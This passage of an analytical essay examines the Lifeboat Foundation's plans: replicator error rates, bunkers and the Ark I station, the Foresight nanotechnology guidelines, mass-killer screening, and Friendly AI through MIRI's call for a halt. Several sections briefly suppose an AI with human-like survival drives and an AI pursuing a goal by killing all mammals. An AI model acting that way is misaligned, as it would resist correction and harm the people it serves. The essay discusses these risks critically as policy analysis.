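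This rough calculation assumes that a copy needs 70 million placements and that any error is fatal. If the wrong reaction at each step requires 0.4 electronvolts more energy than the right one, it will happen about once in five million steps at room temperature. Each copy would then contain about 13 errors, and almost none would work. With a gap of 0.5 electronvolts, about three copies in four would be perfect. At 80 kelvin, either gap would prevent practically all errors. Small differences in chemistry could therefore determine whether these machines threaten the whole world or cannot reproduce outdoors, so $30,000 was a reasonable price for an answer.

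Neither the proposal nor the launch announcement gives a result. In 2011 Freitas and three co-authors published a related computer analysis of faults in diamond-building tools. Even a reassuring result from the proposed study would have left some dangers. Freitas noted that refrigerated factories would still work, so an attacker could use them to make weapons that do not copy themselves. The study also would not have covered replicators made of other materials.

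Molecular nanotechnology of this kind remains hypothetical in 2026. The closest experiments use microscopes that probe a surface with a sharp tip. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used one to remove single silicon atoms from a very cold surface and put others back by mechanical force, and in 2008 an Osaka group swapped tin and silicon atoms at room temperature. Both experiments needed laboratory equipment to move a few atoms, and neither built a working machine, let alone one that could reproduce. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such manufacturing.

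The Lifeboat Foundation's FAQ suggested that an arms race in molecular manufacturing might become possible by 2020, but that was much too early. Van Nedervelde's date of 2040 for a nanoweapon has not passed, but meeting it would now require far faster progress than in the last twenty years. Better computing could speed up design, as he expected, but it cannot change how carbon behaves at room temperature.

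### Bunkers and the Ark

Van Nedervelde is listed first on the byline of the foundation's plan for LifeShield Bunkers. Part of the plan is ordinary disaster preparation: reinforcing hospitals and other critical buildings against nuclear attack, hurricanes and earthquakes. By its estimates, fairly simple methods could reduce deaths by a factor of 10 to 50, and more advanced methods by a factor of over 1,000. People will need the larger reduction, according to the plan, because factories that could build better shelters could also produce large numbers of nuclear weapons.

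The largest bunkers would be permanent communities where children would be born and go to school. The Lifeboat Foundation compares them to Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Eight people moved into it for two years in 1991, and oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in, help that a bunker cut off from a ruined world would not have.

Other members of the foundation made the detailed case for refuges in space. Doehring, in *Space Habitats*, called them a "backup plan" for civilisation but said they would first require much cheaper launches, nearly closed ecosystems, materials from the Moon and asteroids, and protection from radiation and weightlessness. He wrote that habitats will become truly self-sufficient only when people can make the most complicated parts, such as nuclear reactors, away from Earth. Until then, the loss of Earth would eventually doom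 the habitats too.

The foundation's own habitat is Ark I, which Dickey, Doehring and Globus described in *Ark I* as a station for 1,000 residents and 500 visitors, with most of the living quarters in four wheels. Each wheel has a radius of 150 metres and turns about 2.4 times a minute, which gives normal weight at the rim. Each could sustain its own ecosystem if the rest of the station were destroyed. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ark I Design/Construction*, individual rooms can also be sealed to serve as temporary lifeboats.

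One way to stop cosmic rays is to cover the hull with ten tons of material per square metre, probably from the Moon or asteroids. If each wheel were a tube ten metres across, the four wheels would need about 1.2 million tonnes, nearly 3,000 times the mass of the International Space Station. Magnetic shielding would weigh less, but nobody has protected a crew that way.

In 2005 the foundation invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join its scientific advisory board, and he published his refusal in *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005). He thought grey goo unlikely, considered climate change and nuclear proliferation more pressing, and doubted that anyone could know which precautions would help against something so speculative. For all he knew, an ark might attract hostile aliens. In the comments he added that people had not even wanted to settle Antarctica permanently, which would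 be far easier than settling space. His doubts about unknown side effects are reasonable for an ark or a planetary immune system but hardly apply to stronger hospitals, which would be useful in disasters that happen every year.

### Six million times the security

One of the Lifeboat Foundation's arguments for leaving Earth is that the planet would need security six million times stricter than a colony's to be equally likely to survive. The foundation does not explain how it reached this figure, but six billion people divided by a colony's 1,000 residents is six million.

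The ratio follows from a simple model. If each of N people has an independent probability p of destroying the community, its chance of survival is

S = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Two communities are equally safe when pN is the same for both. If N is six million times larger on Earth, p must be six million times smaller there. The same reasoning explains why the SIMAD is so alarming in a large population.

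A colonist is probably more likely to destroy the colony than someone on Earth is to destroy everyone, but the model assumes otherwise. A colonist might need only a bomb or access to the air supply, whereas killing everyone on Earth would take a weapon that nobody has yet built. If each person were a million times more likely to destroy the colony, Earth would need only six times the security. Screening the colonists would raise that figure by an unknown amount. The risks are also not independent, since an ideology or a power struggle can turn many people violent at once.

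The foundation argues more convincingly in the same passage that when one colony fails, the others survive and can learn from its mistake. If ten colonies each had an even chance of surviving and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one survived. The foundation's argument also fits the view in Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) that Earth is a single point of failure, although that essay also counts closed systems on Earth as reserves.

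Dickey and his co-authors also promoted the ark as an escape from surveillance. They wrote that people who wanted a lot of privacy could live on a small ship with a couple of thousand others who trusted each other. Van Nedervelde's network offered no such escape to the billions of people who would not be on board.

### What a refuge could survive

A well-stocked bunker could protect people from a nuclear war or a pandemic if they sealed it in time, and would cost far less than a habitat in orbit. It would protect them less against ecophagy. The foundation rejects undersea colonies because grey goo could still reach them, and the same objection applies to bunkers.

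A refuge in space would be better protected from grey goo. The goo could not leave Earth's gravity on its own, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ*, although a meteor strike might throw some into space or a passenger might carry some aboard. The foundation therefore recommends launching early, searching everyone who boards and keeping colonies as far from Earth as possible. Ark I would nevertheless begin only 400 kilometres up, to make trade and tourism easier, and its 500 visitors could bring in a slow-acting disease before anyone knew of an outbreak.

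No refuge is likely to be safe from a hostile superintelligence, one of van Nedervelde's four great dangers. Distance protects people from a disaster that stays where it began, but a superintelligence could follow them, as a commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out. It might also control the computers their air and water depend on.

In 2007 the foundation absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which the journalist William Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro had founded to keep a record of human knowledge on the Moon. They also wanted a base there from which people could repopulate the Earth. The base matters because survivors who had lost modern technology could not travel to the Moon to read an archive, and might have no equipment to receive its signals.

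### What the foundation achieved

The foundation's resources were tiny compared with its plans. By late 2011 it had raised a little over $500,000 and spent most of it on conferences and publishing papers. In 2013 it reported another $72,000 in Bitcoin donations and pledges. Sonia Arrison, a writer on its advisory board, described it as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". The foundation later helped pay for school experiments on a high-altitude glider.

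A volunteer, Michael Dickey, did most of the design and all of the graphics for Ark I while working full-time for a pharmaceutical company, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Dickey*. In its current programme list, the foundation says only that design of the station has begun. BioShield's $100 billion would be about 200,000 times everything the foundation had raised by 2011. Freitas's study would have taken about 6% of the money raised.

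## Institutions, rules and the safety of advanced AI

Seven years before the Lifeboat Foundation announced its first programmes, van Nedervelde helped write the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, a voluntary code for an industry that did not yet exist. He and eleven others, including Eric Drexler and the law professor Glenn Reynolds, drafted the guidelines in February 1999 at a three-day workshop in Monterey, California, sponsored by the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

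It is unclear how much of the text is van Nedervelde's. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes him as a co-author, but the twelve worked as a group and others revised the text. Jacobstein recounts in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-copying technologies in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy joined a workshop on the draft the next month and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The first public version followed on 14 June, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

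### Rules for machines nobody had built

The central rule in the version published by the Foresight Institute is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could meet it in several ways. A machine might depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. Or it might need instructions broadcast by a transmitter to copy itself, so that switching off the transmitter would stop the copying.

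The Guidelines recommend that machines carrying their own blueprint encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole text. In living things, a small error sometimes produces a slightly different organism that still works, and natural selection acts on the difference. A scrambled blueprint produces nothing that works, so the machines could not evolve. The Guidelines also recommend built-in expiry dates and audit trails that would let investigators trace a machine to its source.

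Other rules concern who gets the technology. Anyone could buy the finished products unless these endangered global security, but only responsible parties who had accepted the Guidelines would get the means of developing them. In van Nedervelde's 2013 forecast of a nanoweapon, four engineers start with off-the-shelf equipment that can make self-copying machines. The Guidelines, which he helped to write, would keep such equipment off the open market. His forecast therefore assumes that the Guidelines will fail or that too few people will adopt them.

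The participants wrote rules so early mainly because safety features are easiest to add before companies have settled on their designs. They also wanted to prevent badly informed laws. Their precedent was the code for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted experiments for review, and the NIH relaxed the rules over time. Unlike Foresight, however, the NIH could withhold grants from institutions that broke its rules.

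Early rules can also target the wrong machine. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that factories of specialised tools could do the manufacturing without any free-standing machine able to copy itself. Jacobstein adopted this argument in the 2006 revision and compared a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The change made the central rule easier to obey, since honest manufacturers would lose little by avoiding replicators. It also meant that anyone who built a replicator for the open environment would probably be doing so deliberately.

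### The one in ten thousand who ignore the rules

The workshop did not endorse a treaty. Its members argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it.

Such a ban looks better than that against lone attackers if the people who evade it are no more dangerous than anyone else. If one capable person in a million is willing to commit mass murder, ten million capable people would include about ten attackers. A ban that stopped 99.99% of them all would leave a thousand capable people, and the chance of an attack would fall from near certainty to about 0.1%. But those planning mass murder have the strongest reason to evade the ban, and if all ten were among the thousand, it would stop none of them.

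The same objection is more serious for a voluntary code, which more than one person in ten thousand is likely to ignore. The Guidelines could reduce accidents and careless engineering, but their editor, Jacobstein, accepted in 2006 that most guidelines and built-in controls "can be circumvented by a sophisticated and determined adversary". He wrote that stopping one might require active monitoring and an immune system, which is the kind of defence that the Lifeboat Foundation was proposing as NanoShield.

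The code had little visible effect on law or industry. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the nanotechnology firm Zyvex as the code's first corporate supporter, but both of them worked there and had helped draft it. The physicist Freeman Dyson liked the use of encryption and thought the rules were perhaps "a bit too cautious".

In 2003 the Guidelines influenced a bill that passed the US House of Representatives. It called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. The National Research Council's 2006 review of that question was inconclusive. The Foresight Institute also joined the work on international standards. *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*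 calls the process "glacial" and reports that after three years the standards body ISO still had no ratified definition of "nanotechnology".

### A United Nations that reacts in time

By 2013 van Nedervelde wanted public institutions to do more. In the Gizmodo interview, he proposed improving global governance so that the UN and other transnational organisations could be "credibly effective at rapidly reacting" to an existential threat. He did not specify what powers they would have or who would decide that a threat was existential. He later signed the *Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014), a manifesto by transhumanists who want democratic control of new technology. It also calls for transnational cooperation against such threats without describing any institution.

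The speed van Nedervelde asked for would be hard to achieve. In Freitas's gray dust scenario, the sky could go dark within hours of the first detectable dimming. The UN Security Council can meet at short notice, but any of its five permanent members can veto action, and one of them might own the weapon. A body that had to act within hours would need equipment, orders and legal authority in advance. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an existential threat, and then let outsiders act on their territory without seeking further permission.

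Such a body could also provide the enforcement that MAPPS lacks, but it could hardly enforce anything against the five states with a veto, which are all nuclear powers.

For AI, the UN has so far created a more modest body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN chose the panel's 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Belgian philosopher*, an article from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). They serve for three years and report annually. Their reports may help governments recognise a danger sooner, but annual reporting is much slower than the rapid reaction van Nedervelde had in mind.

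### Screening for future mass killers

His other proposal was "a humanity-wide psychological immune system". Schools and other institutions would monitor people whose behaviour was persistently and markedly deviant, to find potential SIMADs while they were young. Security services would monitor "mental behavior", and public health systems would monitor and try to improve mental health. He did not describe a test or say what would happen to a person it identified.

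False alarms would be an even bigger problem here than for the sensor network. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people would become mass killers, and that a test is 99% accurate both ways: it identifies 99% of the future killers and clears 99% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 792 people. It would also flag 1% of the others, about 80 million. The chance that a flagged person is a future killer would be

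792 / (792 + 80,000,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

If each flagged person needed ten hours of expert assessment, the work would occupy 400,000 specialists for a year. The test would still miss eight killers, and in van Nedervelde's model one is enough to cause a catastrophe. To keep false alarms from outnumbering correct ones, the test could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in ten million.

He might reply that he wanted to monitor only people who already behaved strangely. If these people were 1% of the population and included all 800 future killers, the false alarms would fall to about 800,000, or roughly a thousand for each correct one. A second test would reduce false alarms by a similar factor if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but two psychological tests are likely to misjudge many of the same people. A clever, patient attacker may also not behave strangely, or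 may learn which answers to avoid.

The 99% figure is also generous, because psychologists, like the machines watching the sensor data, would have no past SIMADs to learn from. They could study ordinary mass murderers, but SIMADs may be quite different people. Prediction from childhood would be harder still. Theodore Kaczynski, van Nedervelde's own example, went to Harvard at 16 and sent his first bomb at 36, so a school would have had to distinguish him from many other gifted, solitary boys twenty years in advance.

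The ethical objection is that nearly everyone the system singled out would be innocent, and many would be children. A flag on a child's record could affect their schooling, work and treatment by the police for life, because of something they have not done and almost certainly never will. The word "deviant" is also vague enough to be dangerous. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents as mentally ill and confined them to hospitals, and a worldwide screening system would give other governments the same opportunity. The declaration that van Nedervelde signed in 2014 starts from "individual self-determination", which is hard to reconcile with compulsory monitoring of people's minds.

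Offering good mental health care to any isolated or angry young person is a stronger part of the proposal. It would help many people even if it never stopped a SIMAD, and an unnecessary conversation with a counsellor does little harm. But it works only if people trust the counsellor. If health services passed their findings to the police, the people with the most violent thoughts would have the most reason to stay away.

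### His record on artificial intelligence

Neither the screening nor the Guidelines would do much about an unfriendly superintelligence, which van Nedervelde ranked among the four gravest human-made risks. In the interview, he said little more about it, but Barrat warned that such a system might be badly programmed or have human-like survival drives.

A 2008 biography lists van Nedervelde as a "Counsel Member" of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit concerned with making advanced AI safe. He was also on the board of advisers of Adaptive A.I., the parent company of SmartAction, which sells automated telephone agents. He has no known technical proposal for making AI safe. This gap in his plans matters because his sensor network relied on machines to spot suspicious patterns and would have let them observe human life to an extraordinary extent.

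Van Nedervelde also wanted to spread advanced intelligence. In *Awaken the Universe*, a July 2008 talk in the virtual world Second Life, he introduced the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which he had co-founded. He called it an "unreligion", meaning a group that would offer the community and ethical insights of a religion without its unscientific beliefs. He read from its prospectus, in which members set out to "permeate our universe with benign intelligence". They would transfer human minds to computers, turn ordinary matter into material that computes, and eventually create new universes. He assured the audience that all of this was meant seriously.

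In the passage he read, safety depends entirely on intelligence being "benign." The passage calls for intelligence to expand responsibly, but it does not define benign intelligence or explain what would keep it benign as it grew. The Singularity Institute was trying to solve that problem.

### Friendly AI as a strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000, used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals would remain good for humans even after it became far more intelligent than they are. The strategy was to work out how to build such a system and then build it before anyone built a dangerous one. A friendly superintelligence could then protect people from unfriendly ones, which people could not do for themselves.

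The Lifeboat Foundation adopted this idea for its own AI programme. *AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other members of the foundation's advisory board, calls Friendly AI "the best defense against unfriendly AI" and supports the institute's proposal. Van Nedervelde is not one of the three named authors.

Their best argument is that harmless-sounding goals can be dangerous. An AI told to eradicate malaria might do so by killing all mammals, including the humans who carry the disease. Fixing such blunders would not be enough. If Plato had built an obedient superintelligence, they write, it would have created his ideal society and preserved it forever, preventing every social advance since. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should instead aim for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody has found a way to compute that, or shown that humanity would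 agree on one answer.

Bach and colleagues' own remedies are less convincing. They want AI to have empathy, so that it will "feel our pain and share our hopes", but they also dismiss the fear of a rebellious AI by arguing that human emotions evolved and that designers have no reason to copy them. Empathy is one of those emotions, so designers would have to build it in deliberately, and the proposal does not explain how. Bach and colleagues also recommend giving AI equal rights, in the hope that it will grant humans the same once it has overtaken them, and treating farm animals better as an example to it. These measures could influence an AI that already cares about fairness, which the one in the malaria example does not.

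On 6 April 2015 the Lifeboat Foundation launched a more practical project called Interactive Friendly AI. This prototype chatbot was meant to explain the risks and benefits of AI and to help develop methods for later research (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). The foundation complained that most work on Friendly AI "just produces papers", and invited the public to send in flowcharts of questions and answers. Such a chatbot could teach people about the problem but do little to solve it, because a program that follows a flowchart has no goals that might go wrong.

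### From Friendly AI to a proposed halt

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It spent years on mathematical questions, such as how an AI could be sure that an improved version of itself would keep the same goals. In 2020 it announced that its main newer line of research had largely failed.

By then the field had also moved away from the kind of machine that Friendly AI assumed. Bach and colleagues write that an AI programmed without bugs will do what its inventor programmed it to do. Today's leading systems learn most of their behaviour from enormous amounts of data, and no programmer writes their goals line by line. Developers can train them to be helpful and test the results, but they cannot check a system's goals just by reading its code.

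MIRI had set out to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a superintelligence, but it concluded that nobody was likely to solve the problem in time. In January 2024 it began to prioritise persuading governments and the public over technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Two months later MIRI researchers released a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and track the specialised chips it requires.

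This is close to a proposal Barrat had made to io9 in 2013, which readers could easily mistake for van Nedervelde's. Barrat wanted a global public-private partnership, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to supervise everyone trying to build AI with human-level general abilities. Until it existed, a wealthy consortium would recruit the best researchers and help them proceed cautiously, or pay them to stop. The payments might have slowed a small field for a while, but they would also have rewarded anyone who could present himself as a threat.

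The comparison with nuclear energy is useful because the IAEA's inspectors can count something physical. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and difficult to make. Jacobstein pointed out that mature nanotechnology would have no such bottleneck, since it could use carbon. AI falls between the two. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from only a few factories, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a large secret project.

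Inspectors would have much less chance of controlling a finished model, because anyone who obtains it can copy it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. They would also need access to the laboratories of intelligence agencies, which worried Barrat more than small groups did. The IAEA is not a very encouraging precedent for such access, because the treaty it helps to enforce allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons.
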